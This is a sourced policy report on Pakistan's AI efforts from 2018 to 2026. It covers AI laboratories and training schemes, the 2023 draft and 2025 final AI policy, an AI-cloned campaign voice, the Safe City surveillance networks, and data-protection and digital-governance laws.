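# Pakistan's National AI Policy, Safe City surveillance and autonomous-weapons diplomacy, 2018 to 2026

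## Laboratories, training schemes, a draft policy and an AI-voiced election campaign, 2018 to 2024

Since 2018 Pakistan has pursued artificial intelligence (AI) through public laboratories, mass training schemes, a national policy, police camera networks and military drones. Since 2013 it has also called at the United Nations for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In 2022, 64 per cent of the country's population of about 224 million were under 30, and the federal government has promoted AI largely as a source of skills and growth for young people. The early effort was civilian and cheap. It began with university laboratories in 2018, and a draft national policy followed in May 2023. By the end of that year a jailed politician was addressing voters in an AI-generated voice.

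### Who handles AI

Four bodies do most of the federal work. The Ministry of Information Technology and Telecommunication (MoITT) writes digital policy, including the AI policy. The planning ministry controls the federal development budget, so large projects need its approval. The Higher Education Commission (HEC) funds university research and approves degrees. Golra and Khalid, in *Building a robust, resilient digital ecosystem*, count 38 universities that the HEC has allowed to offer AI programmes. Ignite, a state-run technology fund, pays for research, start-ups and training in information technology.

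Pakistan's provinces hold much of the data that an AI system would need. Digital Rights Foundation's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2025* (2025) points out that the constitution gives them considerable autonomy. They also have their own information technology boards, which already build online services for citizens. The country has eight separate authorities for driving licences alone. A federal ministry can set a data standard but needs the provinces to apply it.

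The military's influence is harder to judge. The National University of Sciences and Technology (NUST) in Islamabad, which hosts the main public AI centre, has had retired officers in its leadership. Its rector in 2018, Naweed Zaman, was a retired lieutenant general, and a government Press Information Department release lists a retired air vice marshal as pro-rector for research. The chair of the committee behind the 2025 policy wrote in *How AI Policy 2025 can shape a digital future for all* that the armed forces were among its participants. None of these accounts records what officers asked for in these institutions or whether they got it.

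### The National Centre of Artificial Intelligence

The National Centre of Artificial Intelligence (NCAI) is older than any federal AI policy. In May 2017, a project committee under the planning minister approved it in principle as a group of eight laboratories with four computing clusters, according to CW Pakistan's *Pakistan's First Ever National Center for Artificial Intelligence Gets Approved* (2017). It opened in March 2018 with nine laboratories in six universities, led by NUST. The Express Tribune (2018) reported that HEC and the Planning Commission had chosen the laboratories and their heads by competition.

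Business Recorder's *Govt allocates Rs1.1bn for Artificial Intelligence projects in Pakistan* gives the centre's budget as Rs1.1 billion over three years. The proposal had requested about three times as much for the first year alone, roughly Rs3.25 billion, according to ProPakistani.

NCAI's clearest achievement is in teaching. It wrote a curriculum for postgraduate AI degrees, which HEC approved in 2019. It also runs a two-day AI workshop for managers, and its courses for students have extended to digital marketing and search engine optimisation. Outside teaching, its researchers have built a system that monitors crops for disease, which NCAI has shown to a Turkish delegation.

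NCAI claims 221 AI products on its page *Labs & Research Areas*. Golra and Khalid give more than 220 "AI-based products and design solutions" and add 37 spin-off companies, but both teach at the business school of NUST, the centre's host university, so their figures are not an independent check. The category is also loose, since a design solution might be a system in daily use at a hospital or a prototype that never left the laboratory. No independent evaluation of the centre has been found. According to The News, HEC has since appointed NUST's rector to a national chair on AI and robotics. The chair's work with a panel of experts includes a "comprehensive assessment" of the field and in particular of the national centres, including NCAI, so the rector would be leading an assessment of a centre that NUST hosts.

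### Mass training under the president's name

President Arif Alvi launched the Presidential Initiative for Artificial Intelligence and Computing (PIAIC) in December 2018. Private and charitable partners do much of the work, including the software company Panacloud, the Pakistan Stock Exchange and the large charity Saylani Welfare. Saylani's page *PIAIC* describes the scheme as a partnership for "deserving students". At its launch, PIAIC offered one-year courses in AI, cloud computing and blockchain, and ProPakistani described the AI course as being for absolute beginners.

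PIAIC has changed its syllabus to keep up with the industry. The main course it now advertises lasts five quarters and teaches students to build and run AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In the fourth quarter, students sit a supervised examination set by the American AI company Anthropic. A pass rate would be a useful measure of the scheme because PIAIC does not mark the examination, but we have not found one.

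*An Overview of PIAIC*, a guide on a property website and so a weak source, called PIAIC's courses "highly subsidised" and said they were offered in 28 cities. Enrolment is now free. No accounts have been found that show who covers the cost or how much of it is public money.

Enrolment figures are plentiful by comparison. Technology Times reported that 17,452 people across the country had qualified for the entry test and that 5,017 sat it in Karachi, in the first phase. PIAIC today advertises "17,000+ learners", and an announcement on its site credits the PIAIC team with training more than 100,000 Pakistanis in AI and IT. None of these figures is a count of graduates. "Trained" can also cover very different amounts of study, because the same announcement offers a PIAIC certificate to people who attend a one-day course and pass an examination on it the following week. No completion rate was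 found for the long courses, nor any independent evaluation of what became of the students.

### The draft policy of 2023

The Ministry of IT & Telecom (MoITT) released its draft AI policy in May 2023. The *Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy* says that NCAI, PIAIC and two other centres "have performed well in their domains", but gives no figures to support this. It sets fifteen targets under four headings: awareness and skills, the market for AI, trust and regulation, and the transformation of government and industry. The table lists the main targets, along with one goal for cities from the body of the draft.

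| Goal in the 2023 draft | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A National AI Fund, split off from Ignite | 2023 |
| An AI directorate under a data protection commission | 2024 |
| Awareness of AI among 90 per cent of people with internet access | 2026 |
| At least 1,000 funded research projects | 2026 |
| More than 2,000 patent filings | 2026 |
| Centres of excellence in Karachi, Lahore and Islamabad | 2026 |
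| 1 million people trained in AI, and 10,000 new trainers | 2027 |
| AI in use in at least 50 municipalities | 2030 |

The target of a million trained people was the figure that people remembered. MoITT planned to reach it with 200,000 certified trainings a year for five years, and justified the pace as a way to supply at least a tenth of the world's AI workforce. Five years from the draft's release would have ended in 2028, after the deadline. The trainings would also reach fewer than a million people if some students took a second course. The patent target has a similar timing problem, because elsewhere in the draft MoITT proposed to support 400 patents a year, and at that rate reaching 2,000 would take until 2028.

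The ministry would order Ignite to give at least 30 per cent of its funds every year, permanently, to a new National AI Fund. The federal development budget would add working capital for the first two years. The fund could also raise foreign grants and invest alongside private companies, and it would have to publish an annual audit. MoITT called the fund's board independent but reserved the chair for one of its own senior officials. The draft gave no sum in rupees, so a reader could not tell whether the fund would cover the targets.

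The draft proposed an AI Regulatory Directorate, which would set standards for data, advise other regulators, and run a "sandbox" where companies could test new systems under supervision. It would also issue guidelines against disinformation made with generative AI, which produces text, images and sound. The draft gave it no power to fine anyone. MoITT placed the directorate inside a National Commission for Personal Data Protection. That commission did not exist, because parliament had not passed the data protection law needed to create it.

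In the draft policy, the ministry also wanted the centres of excellence to speed the spread of camera surveillance to "even smaller cities" using computer vision, software that recognises people and objects. It listed "autonomous kill choices by machines" among worrying uses of AI but proposed no rule for them.

### What the critics said

Lawyers and commentators criticised the regulator first. *Pakistan's AI policy draft is missing a few essentials* (2023), a commentary in The Friday Times, noted that the data protection bill dated from 2018 and called its passage "extremely unlikely" in the politics of the day. The federal cabinet reportedly approved the bill that July, after a process that Privacy International, a British campaign group, considered opaque and without open consultation. The bill then stalled. In February 2024 a data privacy lawyer wrote in Dawn's *Collecting dust* (2024)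 that the ministry had done things in the wrong order. The Friday Times forecast has held up, as Digital Rights Foundation (2026) still described the legislation as pending in July 2026.

Passing the bill would also have created problems for the AI policy. The Asia Internet Coalition, which represents global internet companies, told the IT minister that the two conflicted in a 2023 letter that Business Recorder covered at length. The bill would have required "critical" personal data to stay in Pakistan without defining the term, and it restricted decisions made by machines without human involvement. Developers would have had less access to foreign computing and fewer lawful uses for what they built. The coalition's members profit when data moves freely, and it wanted to delete the storage rules entirely, along with every limit on automated decisions that would affect AI development. That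 would have removed protections that ordinary people might want. But the two texts did conflict, although MoITT had claimed they were compatible.

There was also the question of whether the state could do any of it. The Friday Times' commentator saw new red tape in the centres and the directorate, a risky fund in a weak economy, and a planned citizen portal that provincial IT boards could already provide. Jahangir (2023), in *Policy Shortfalls*, objected that MoITT had neglected the private sector and leaned on the public development budget. The Islamabad Policy Research Institute, a think tank, doubted that the country had the money or the trained people. This last criticism seems to me the most solid of the institute's points, but

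IPRI's *Decoding Pakistan's National AI Policy 2023* (2023) also faults the draft for lacking measurable objectives, even though it set fifteen dated targets. The paper's complaint about inclusion is overstated too, since MoITT had reserved scholarships for women and people with disabilities. The draft did lack a costing that tied the targets to a budget.

Some responses were favourable. In *Pakistan's Draft National AI Policy*, a summary for the International Bar Association, the Karachi lawyer Iqbal (2023) praised the draft as detailed and comprehensive and asked mainly for rules on political bias in AI systems.

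Critics disagree on whether MoITT consulted the public. The lawyer in Dawn wrote that it had released the draft without consultation, but The Friday Times reported in June 2023 that the text was open for public comment, and Digital Rights Foundation submitted feedback that July. Complaints about what happened next are better founded, since the ministry missed its December 2023 deadline for finishing the policy. More than a year after the draft's release, The Friday Times' *Pakistan's AI Aspirations* complained of "an uncomfortable silence" and of confusion over whether the document had ever been just a draft. MoITT had contributed to that confusion by thanking people in the acknowledgements for their part in the policy's "ratification". The cabinet did not approve a successor until 2025, and that version kept the fund and the plan for a million trainees.

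### Imran Khan's cloned voice

While the draft was with the ministry, a political party used generative AI in a national election. Imran Khan, prime minister until 2022, had been in jail since August 2023, and his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), said the authorities would not let it hold public rallies. On the night of 17 December, it held a rally online. The five-hour stream ended with a four-minute speech in an AI-generated version of Khan's voice, which GZERO Media's *Virtual Khan generates real-world controversy* called a first for Pakistan.

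Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023) reports that, according to PTI, Khan sent out a shorthand script through his lawyers and party staff expanded it into his style of speaking. They then turned the text into audio with a tool from ElevenLabs, a synthetic-voice company. *Former Pakistani Prime Minister Imran Khan Addresses Supporters from Jail* (2023) explains that the tool learned to imitate Khan from recordings of his old speeches. PTI laid the audio over old footage and still pictures, and at intervals a caption identified it as the "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes".

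Dawn reported that more than 4.5 million people watched the rally on Facebook, X and YouTube. That total may count some viewers more than once, and it covers the whole stream, so fewer people may have watched the last four minutes. The monitoring group NetBlocks recorded seven hours of restrictions on social media that night, but the telecommunications regulator said access was normal overall. Listeners were divided about the result. A business manager in Lahore found the voice unconvincing and the grammar strange, but gave the party credit for trying.

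PTI used Khan's cloned voice again to deliver a victory speech after the vote of 8 February 2024, in which his side won the most seats but not a majority. According to Fortune (2024), his team had been making such videos since December from his notes and written scripts. The December caption and viewing figure apply to the rally, not to this speech.

The same election also brought deepfakes, AI-made recordings of people saying things they never said, that falsely announced boycotts of the vote and gave supporters who believed them a reason to stay at home. Deepfakes can use the same technique as PTI's speech, but they differ in consent and labelling. According to PTI, Khan supplied the notes and wanted the speech made, whereas a forger puts words in someone's mouth. Viewers in December could also read on the screen that the voice was artificial and that the words were only based on Khan's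 notes. Both safeguards matter, because a clone that the speaker has approved still misleads an audience that takes it for a live recording, and a label does not give a forger the right to use someone's voice.

Khan's imprisonment weakened both safeguards. Voters had only the party's word that the script came from him, and he could not appear in public to disown a fake. An intermittent caption is also easily lost when someone shares a short clip. PTI may even have made forgeries easier to believe by making a synthetic Khan familiar, though no study was found that tests this.

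This section does not establish how fact-checkers and the Election Commission of Pakistan dealt with the boycott clips, or how many people the clips reached. MoITT had wanted an AI directorate to write guidelines on this kind of disinformation, but the directorate did not exist on election day. The 2025 legislation on online falsehoods came about a year later.

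## Safe City camera networks in Lahore and Islamabad, 2016 to 2026

Police in Islamabad and Lahore had been running large camera networks for years when MoITT proposed in 2023 to extend camera surveillance to smaller cities. Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, built both networks and markets the system as Safe City. Digital Rights Monitor, a Pakistani news site, counts more than 70 such projects in over 50 countries. The basic equipment went into service in both cities, although cameras on Lahore's main roads later broke down. There is much less evidence on how well the face recognition works or whether either network has reduced crime.

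### How a Safe City system works

Street cameras send video to a single control centre, where police also take emergency calls. Shortly before the Islamabad system opened, ProPakistani reported that it had 1,950 cameras, 500 kilometres of optical fibre, a 4G network, a bomb-proof command building, and software for dispatch and face recognition. An operator who sees a robbery, or hears of one from a caller, logs it in the dispatch software and sends a patrol. ProPakistani also reported that a Rapid Response Force could reach its target in three minutes, which seems more like a design goal than a measured time.

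Number-plate software finds the plate in an image, converts its characters to text and checks them against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. Since 2018 the authorities in Lahore have also used their cameras to issue "e-challans", traffic fines addressed to a vehicle's registered owner. The owner may not have been driving, and if the plate was misread or copied, the fine goes to the owner of a different vehicle.

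Face matching is more prone to error. The software turns a face into a set of numbers and compares it with the numbers for each photograph on a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If two sets are close enough, the operator gets an alert. Someone has to choose how close they must be, and a looser setting misses fewer wanted people but flags more innocent ones. Poor light and old photographs make both errors more common. Police in Lahore and Islamabad do not appear to have published error rates.

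In its coverage of the Islamabad launch, Aaj English TV reported that police would check suspicious people and vehicles against data from the National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA), which issues Pakistan's identity cards. A search of NADRA's photographs could in principle identify almost any adult in the street, whereas a watchlist search can find only people the police already want. It is unclear how often the police run such searches.

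### Islamabad

The federal government planned Islamabad's camera network after the 2008 Marriott Hotel bombing. Interior Minister Chaudhry Nisar Ali Khan told the National Assembly that the government had signed the $124 million deal in 2009 (The Express Tribune, *Safe City Project*, 2016). China lent the money at two per cent interest, according to ProPakistani.

Work on the Islamabad network stopped for several years after the Supreme Court intervened. When the government revived the project, it asked London's Metropolitan Police for advice and raised the planned number of cameras from 1,500 to 1,950. NADRA ran the project and Huawei built it. The network opened in June 2016. Reports differ on how many cameras it had, with figures between 1,800 and 1,950. The Islamabad police took it over in 2019.

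ProPakistani put the full cost at Rs15.865 billion, made up of $125 million in foreign spending and about Rs4 billion in local duties and taxes. Dawn later reported a cost of Rs6 billion, which seems too low to cover even the foreign spending.

In 2025, the government still owed Huawei part of the bill for the project. Courts had ordered it to pay, and the interior ministry appealed. According to *ECC flays ministry over court appeal* (Bhutta, 2025), the cabinet's Economic Coordination Committee questioned the decision to appeal and told the ministry to settle.

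### Lahore

Lahore's network belongs to the province. The Punjab Safe Cities Authority (PSCA), set up by a 2015 ordinance, awarded the contract in April 2016 to Huawei, the only bidder. An official told Usman (2016), in *10,000 surveillance cameras to be installed in Lahore*, that the rules barred negotiation with a single bidder but that Huawei had "voluntarily" cut its price from Rs16 billion to Rs12 billion, including operation and maintenance. A 25% cut is large for a company with no competitor, but there was no second bid against which to judge the final price.

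Reports of the system's size also differ. Usman gave a figure of 10,000 cameras, while Dawn's *Safe city deal inked* (2016) gave 8,023 for the first phase, plus at least 800 vehicles carrying cameras. The Punjab government seems to have funded the system, since the PSCA later said the province would have had to pay any extra costs. It is less clear how the province raised the money.

The authority planned to finish the first phase by October 2016. In late September, *Increased security* (Usman, 2016) reported that the system would start the next month in one police division, City, in time for the Muharram religious processions. The system formally opened in January 2018. *Punjab Govt and Huawei inaugurate Lahore Safe City Project* (TechProlonged, 2018) reported that Huawei had by then completed work in five of the city's six divisions, with the last due by the end of the month.

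### Are the projects part of CPEC?

The Lahore and Islamabad projects appear to be only loosely part of the China–Pakistan Economic Corridor (CPEC), the programme of Chinese-financed projects in Pakistan. Islamabad's contract dates from 2009, years before the corridor existed. The provincial government bought Lahore's system from a Chinese company.

Planners of the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor (CPEC) wanted more safe city systems. In December 2017, Pakistan's Planning Commission (2017) published the Long-Term Plan, which lists "safe city construction" among its general aims, alongside e-government and electronic border monitoring, but does not name Lahore or Islamabad. Dawn described a more detailed communications plan under CPEC, with cameras, explosive detectors and scanners on major roads and in crowded places.

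Project lists are better evidence on this point than plans because they show what the two governments had agreed to build. A numbered list from early 2017 in Pakistan & Gulf Economist includes a cross-border fibre cable and a digital television pilot, but the neighbouring entries contain no Safe City project.

### Crime figures and broken cameras

When Chief Minister Maryam Nawaz opened Punjab's province-wide surveillance network in August 2026, the province's officials said that crime had fallen by an estimated 80 per cent, according to The Express Tribune's *Integrated surveillance reaches all districts* (2026). They credited the police, the Crime Control Department and the PSCA together, so even if the estimate is right, it does not isolate the effect of the cameras. The report gives neither a starting year nor the offences counted. Recorded crime also depends on whether victims go to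 the police and whether the police register the complaint.

At the Lahore opening in 2018, Huawei executive Guo Ping said the project had "significantly improved" security. Bloomberg's *Huawei's Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype* (2019) compared the company's safety claims with official crime statistics. In the article, Hillman, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the duty to check such promises falls at least as much on the governments that buy the systems.

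Punjab's districts received cameras in different years, so a researcher could compare crime in early and late districts before and after installation. No such study seems to exist. *The role of safe cities in increasing public safety*, a 2023 university paper, argues that constant monitoring by the PSCA's cameras makes people aware that they could be watched at any time, but that awareness does not show that crime fell.

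Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether the cameras help police find suspects. In September 2017 unknown people put up a flag of the militant group Daesh in Islamabad, and police could not find them despite 1,900 cameras, according to Arab News' *Islamabad's multi-million-dollar 'Safe City Project' fails to deliver results* (2017). In October 2026 the PSCA credited its cameras and an AI system with tracing a man accused of robbing a Lahore bank of Rs1 million. Police arrested him within three hours. Dogar (2026), in *Safe City Credits AI For Bank Robbery Arrest Within Three Hours*, notes that the account comes from the authority alone and that police have not publicly named the suspect. The PSCA says its system established his identity and route, but control room staff could do much of that with ordinary footage and a number plate.

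Any effect on crime also depends on the cameras working, and in Lahore a significant number did not. The Punjab Safe Cities Authority (PSCA) and Huawei settled a dispute over the system in December 2022. Under the terms in the authority's *PSCA and Chinese Company Huawei Signed Settlement Agreement* (2022), Huawei had to get the entire system working at no extra cost to the province and maintain it at the original contract's rate of Rs104 to the dollar, when a dollar cost more than Rs200. The 2016 price had already included operation and maintenance, so Punjab was partly recovering a service it had bought, though the authority called the settlement a big achievement.

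Dawn reported that Huawei's engineers would need about four months to repair the cameras. Six months later the cameras on the main roads were still out of order, and The Express Tribune's *Chinese firm to repair PSCA cameras* (2023) reported a new promise of 6,500 working cameras by 14 August. Any crime figures for Lahore from those years therefore cover a period when only part of the camera network was working.

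### The disputes over access to Lahore's data

In 2019 the BBC reported that Huawei had put Wi-Fi cards in the cabinets that serve Lahore's cameras. Citi Newsroom, which reprinted the report, says there were 1,800 cabinets and that the cards sat behind other equipment. Such a card could give someone nearby, or someone already in the network, another way to reach the cabinet. PSCA staff found the cards, and in 2017 the authority asked Huawei to remove them because they could be misused.

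The two sides mostly agree on what happened next. The PSCA said that Huawei complied promptly and had mentioned the cards in its bidding documents. Daily Pakistan's *Huawei WiFi modules removed from Safe City's surveillance system* reports that a person involved in the project disputed how clear that mention was. According to the authority, Huawei explained that engineers could use Wi-Fi to fix faults without opening the cabinets. Huawei removed the cards before anyone could test whether an outsider could exploit them. The episode shows that the authority did not fully know what was in its cabinets, but it is not evidence that anyone stole footage.

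Leaked images attributed to Safe City cameras also circulated in 2019. It is unclear who released them or whether anyone faced a penalty. If the images were genuine, the most likely weakness was a person with access to a screen, and removing a Wi-Fi card would not prevent that kind of leak.

The most serious accusation came from a former subcontractor, Business Efficiency Solutions (BES), a small Californian software company that had worked with Huawei from 2016 on a $150 million bid for the Punjab project. Its software collected data from government bodies, controlled access to buildings and managed drones, according to Arab News' *Huawei accused of stealing trade secrets, spying in Pakistan* (2021). BES sued Huawei in a federal court in California in August 2021. According to ProPakistani, BES alleged that Huawei had stolen its trade secrets and required it to set up a system in China that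 gave Huawei access to sensitive information about Lahore's citizens and officials.

Huawei denied theft and spying. It said there was no evidence that it had ever put a "backdoor", a hidden means of entry, into its products. In a statement that Technologistan quoted, it confirmed that a copy of the Lahore system existed in China but said this was a test version "physically isolated from the customer's live network". The PSCA's chief operating officer, Muhammad Kamran Khan, said the authority had asked for an explanation and had so far found no evidence of data theft.

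These replies don't establish what data the Chinese version contained. A test system with no connection to Lahore can still hold real records if someone copies them onto it. Khan also said that the authority had added a data security check on Huawei after the issue arose, but that check would reveal little about earlier years. BES was in a commercial dispute with Huawei and had reason to put its case as strongly as possible. Dawn's *Huawei denies allegations of spying in Pakistan* reports that Huawei had already filed for arbitration against BES in Islamabad in September 2018. It is unclear how the arbitration and the lawsuit ended, and the claim about access from China remains an allegation.

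### Expansion and face recognition to late 2026

After Lahore, Punjab extended its camera network to smaller cities. By the end of 2022 the PSCA had installed systems in Kasur and Nankana Sahib and was working on Muridke and Sialkot. By August 2025 it had installed 1,700 of more than 2,000 planned cameras in Rawalpindi, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *Safe City Project installs surveillance cameras across Rawalpindi* (2025). A year later the provincial network covered all 41 districts and two smaller administrative areas, and Maryam Nawaz promised to extend it to every union council, the lowest tier of local government.

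Officials have been less precise about the software. At the August 2026 opening, the PSCA's managing director said AI-enabled cameras "would" make it possible to identify faces and detect weapons. That wording suggests these features were still planned, but two months later the authority credited its AI system with identifying the bank robbery suspect. Face matching may run at only some sites. The chief minister also spoke of "predictive policing", which usually means using past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it, but she did not explain which of these Punjab does.

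Several newer projects would take face recognition beyond fixed cameras. In September 2026, Punjab announced body-worn police cameras with face recognition, number-plate reading and an emergency button. Officers can take these cameras into homes and crowds that pole-mounted cameras don't reach. The cameras will connect to Safe City control rooms in 43 cities, beginning with Lahore, according to The Lahore Times' *Punjab Police Get Body-Worn Cameras First Time, Rollout Starts in Lahore* (2026). Officers had finished their training, but workers were still installing the docking points. Punjab also plans to put more than 12,000 AI-enabled cameras and face-recognition systems in its jails, at a cost of Rs5 billion, according to Shahzad's *Punjab launches Rs5b Safe Jail project* (2026). The authorities have also launched traffic monitoring by AI and drones, according to The Express Tribune's *Al,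 drone traffic watch launched* (2026).

Islamabad is also expanding its camera network. The Rs7.5 billion plan extends coverage to about 90 per cent of the capital and increases the number of police stations covered from 13 to 28. Associated Press of Pakistan's *Safe City Islamabad expansion gets Rs2,699.339 million in PSDP 2026-27* (2026) reported that the federal budget for 2026–27 set aside the final Rs2.7 billion. In early August officials told the interior minister, Mohsin Naqvi, that the work was 85 per cent complete, and he ordered them to finish by 30 September. It is unclear whether they met the deadline.

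### The law on footage and personal data

Pakistan had no data protection act as of late August 2026, and the 2023 bill was still a draft. In *Pakistan can no longer wait for personal data protection law*, published that month, Khan (2026) urged parliament to pass an act. The 2025 AI policy promises privacy safeguards and the Digital Nation Pakistan Act deals with digital government, but neither substitutes for a general data protection law.

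Other rules cover parts of the problem. The 2015 ordinance gave Punjab's authority its legal basis. Article 14 of the constitution protects a person's dignity and the privacy of the home, which makes it hard to apply to a camera on a public road. Criminal law can punish someone who steals or sells data, but only after the fact. Khan argues that a data protection act would work earlier, by requiring organisations to collect only what they need, delete it on time and tell people about breaches. That seems right, but such laws often exempt police work, so the protection of Safe City footage would depend heavily on the act's wording.

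Islamabad's system was to use NADRA's records to identify people. A government inquiry reportedly found that the personal details of 2.7 million citizens held by NADRA had leaked between 2019 and 2023. A leak of facial data would pose a lasting risk because people cannot change their faces.

In June 2026 the federal government was planning a data regulator for federal institutions, with a chief data officer in each, according to Dunya News' *Regulatory authority planned to oversee data governance in federal institutions* (2026). The regulator might cover the Islamabad police, but it may not cover the PSCA, a provincial body with a far larger camera network.

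Islamabad's Safe City cameras gained legal protection in 2026, before the people they film did. In August, Naqvi told officials to finish a Safe City Bill and take it to the National Assembly, according to Dunya News' *Naqvi orders completion of Islamabad Safe City expansion project by Sept 30* (2026). In September, President Asif Ali Zardari approved an ordinance, a temporary law that can take effect without a vote in parliament. It allows fines of up to Rs2 million for each damaged camera, and for encouraging others to cause damage. Protest organisers may also have to pay for damage during their protest, according to Geo News' *New ordinance imposes up to Rs2m fine for damaging Islamabad Safe City* (2026). An authorised officer sets the amount after a hearing, and the person fined has 30 days to appeal to a district judge. The terms announced by the president's office do not cover who may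 view footage or how long the police may keep it.

### Phone interception and internet filtering

Pakistan also runs surveillance systems on telephone and internet networks, and Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) describes two of them. The Web Monitoring System is a national firewall that filters internet traffic, and the Lawful Intercept Management System lets the authorities intercept communications. Amnesty traced the first version of the firewall to the Canadian company Sandvine and a newer one to Geedge Networks of China, with components from Niagara Networks in the United States and Thales in France. The interception system uses technology from the German company Utimaco, supplied through the Emirati firm Datafusion. Amnesty likens the two systems to watchtowers that constantly snoop on ordinary people. Safe City works on video from public places, so Amnesty's findings about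 these two systems are not evidence of what the police do with camera footage.

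## The 2025 laws and National AI Policy, and what had been carried out by December 2026

In January 2025 Pakistan's parliament passed a law to connect the government's databases, but it had still not passed one to protect the personal data in them. In July the cabinet approved a final version of the AI policy that MoITT had first drafted in 2023. The law and the policy both left the detailed rules on AI to bodies that did not yet exist. The government set up one of them, the Pakistan Digital Authority, in August 2025, but progress on the rest was slow.

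### The Digital Nation Pakistan Act

The National Assembly approved the Digital Nation Bill although Imran Khan's party opposed it, according to Nukta's *Pakistan approves Digital Nation Bill despite resistance from Khan’s party*. A Senate committee passed it by four votes to two on 27 January, CW Pakistan (2025) reported, and it became law two days later.

The final text of the *Digital Nation Pakistan Act, 2025* (The Gazette of Pakistan, 2025) creates three bodies. The National Digital Commission sets policy and approves a National Digital Masterplan for sectors such as health, education and farming. The prime minister chairs it, and its 18 members include the four provincial chief ministers, seven federal ministers and the heads of NADRA and the central bank. The Pakistan Digital Authority writes the masterplan and checks that public bodies follow it. The prime minister appoints its chairperson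 and two other members for five years and can remove them if the reasons are recorded. An Oversight Committee reviews the Authority's work and finances. The IT minister convenes it, and the prime minister can dismiss its four private-sector members at any time, so it is not very independent of the government.

The Authority's powers are mostly administrative. If a public body ignores the masterplan, the Authority sends a notice with a deadline and then reports the body to the Commission, which can take "further remedial actions". The Act sets no fines. The Authority can also set and enforce AI standards, but only if the Commission assigns it that task, and it must not overlap with other regulators.

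NADRA will issue a digital identity, a credential that lets a person use services online. A "data exchange layer" will let government bodies share records and let companies use public data without handing over proprietary data. Pakistan's Press Information Department promised services and documents on mobile phones and an end to queues, and said the plan would integrate governmental, social and economic data through the identification system. That would make services easier to use, but it could also help officials build a profile of one person from many records.

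As safeguards, the Act keeps each public body responsible for its own data and gives priority to any law that protects citizens' data rights. The second safeguard has little effect, though, without a general data protection law.

Amnesty International (2025) wrote to the IT minister nine days after the Act took effect and asked the government to reopen it and remove Sections 23 and 29. Section 23 protects officials and consultants from legal action over anything they do in good faith. A claimant has to prove bad faith or gross negligence beyond reasonable doubt, normally the standard for a criminal conviction. Section 29 bars courts from hearing challenges to decisions under the Act. A person who lost access to a benefit because of a faulty digital record could therefore struggle to get a remedy. Amnesty also asked for non-digital access to essential services and for a human rights assessment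 before any digital identity system starts.

Pakistani commentators had other complaints about the Act. The lawyer Rafique (2026), in *A Digital Nation Without Digital Rights*, described it as mainly administrative. Dawn's *Digital Confusion Pakistan* warned that slow, top-down procedures would burden young Pakistani platforms. Most duties in the Act fall on public bodies, but the Authority can also enforce data rules on private companies, so the burden on platforms will depend on the regulations it writes.

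The Act established the Authority in law at once, but the government did not notify it until 19 August 2025, nearly seven months later, according to BOL News' *Federal Government launches Pakistan Digital Authority* (2025). Sohail Munir became chairperson and Muhammad J. Sear a member, while the third seat was still empty, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Pakistan Establishes Pakistan Digital Authority Under Digital Nation Bill*. Work on AI started later still. Sheikh (2026) noted in *New toy, old system* that in August 2026 the Authority was advertising for an adviser to help set up standards and oversight for responsible AI.

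### The Senate's AI bill and the cybercrime law

In 2024, Senator Afnan Ullah Khan, a member of the ruling party, proposed a private member's bill to create a separate AI regulator, the National Artificial Intelligence Commission, in Islamabad. The bill included fines of Rs1.5 billion to Rs2.5 billion, and possibly more for spreading sensitive or classified data. Shah (2024) reported in *Senate bill seeks to regulate AI, proposes billion-rupee fines* that the bill did not specify which violations would bring a fine. This was a serious gap, because even the smallest fine would have exceeded NCAI's original three-year budget.

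Critics wanted different things. Nighat Dad, founder of Digital Rights Foundation, told Shah that the bill referred to privacy in a country with no privacy law. Asad Baig of Media Matters for Democracy, a Pakistani media rights group, noted that the bill did not specifically address deepfakes and saw no need yet for an AI law. Amnesty wanted a binding law, but a stricter one that banned public facial recognition and predictive policing, both of which Punjab's officials have promoted. It also objected that the government could change the commission's size and its members' qualifications, and that people would have to pay to have a complaint processed.

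MoITT opposed the bill because it considered a regulator premature. According to Business Recorder, the ministry said more than 50 countries had a national AI policy or strategy but fewer than ten had legislation. It wanted to deal with data governance and data protection first. That order makes sense, but the government had left the data protection bill unfinished for years, so waiting for it could postpone AI regulation indefinitely.

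The Senate's IT committee was still discussing the bill on 31 July 2025, the day after the cabinet approved the AI policy, according to UrduPoint's *Senate IT committee reviews AI regulation* (2025). The bill now "stands withdrawn" because the committee neither passed nor rejected it, according to the Senate of Pakistan's official summary, *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2024*. It is unclear whether anyone has introduced a replacement.

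In January 2025, Parliament amended the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act to make it an offence to intentionally spread "false or fake" information that is likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest. The penalty is up to three years in prison, a fine of up to Rs2 million, or both. The amendment also creates an authority that can order platforms to remove or block unlawful content. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the amendment does not name AI but can apply to AI-made content. The offence may not cover every harmful deepfake, because a forged call to boycott an election, like those of 2024, could keep voters at home without causing panic or disorder.

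### The policy of July 2025

Pakistan's cabinet unanimously approved the AI policy on 30 July 2025. The Ministry of IT and Telecom's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) has six pillars. The first covers research and start-ups, with centres of excellence in seven cities. The second covers awareness and training, including 3,000 scholarships and 20,000 paid internships a year. The third covers security and safeguards, and the fourth covers the use of AI in sectors such as health, farming and policing. The last two cover infrastructure, including a national network of computing centres, and international partnerships.

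The committee that worked on the policy included NCAI's chairman and PIAIC's chief operating officer. Both knew the field well, but their institutions could benefit from public spending on research and training.

An AI Council chaired by the IT minister is to direct the whole effort. Its members include three federal secretaries, the provincial chief secretaries and the heads of the HEC and the Pakistan Digital Authority. It also has one expert each from academia, industry, civil society and citizen advocacy groups, and representatives from sectors such as health and farming. A cell inside MoITT handles daily work.

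As in the 2023 draft, the National AI Fund is to receive at least 30 per cent of Ignite's research and development fund. Most of the policy's research money would therefore come out of an existing budget, and other technology projects could lose funding. MoITT has replaced the fund's planned board with a committee, which is due to be formed within two months of the policy's enactment. The AI Council can guide how the money is spent. The ministry again gave no total cost for the policy.

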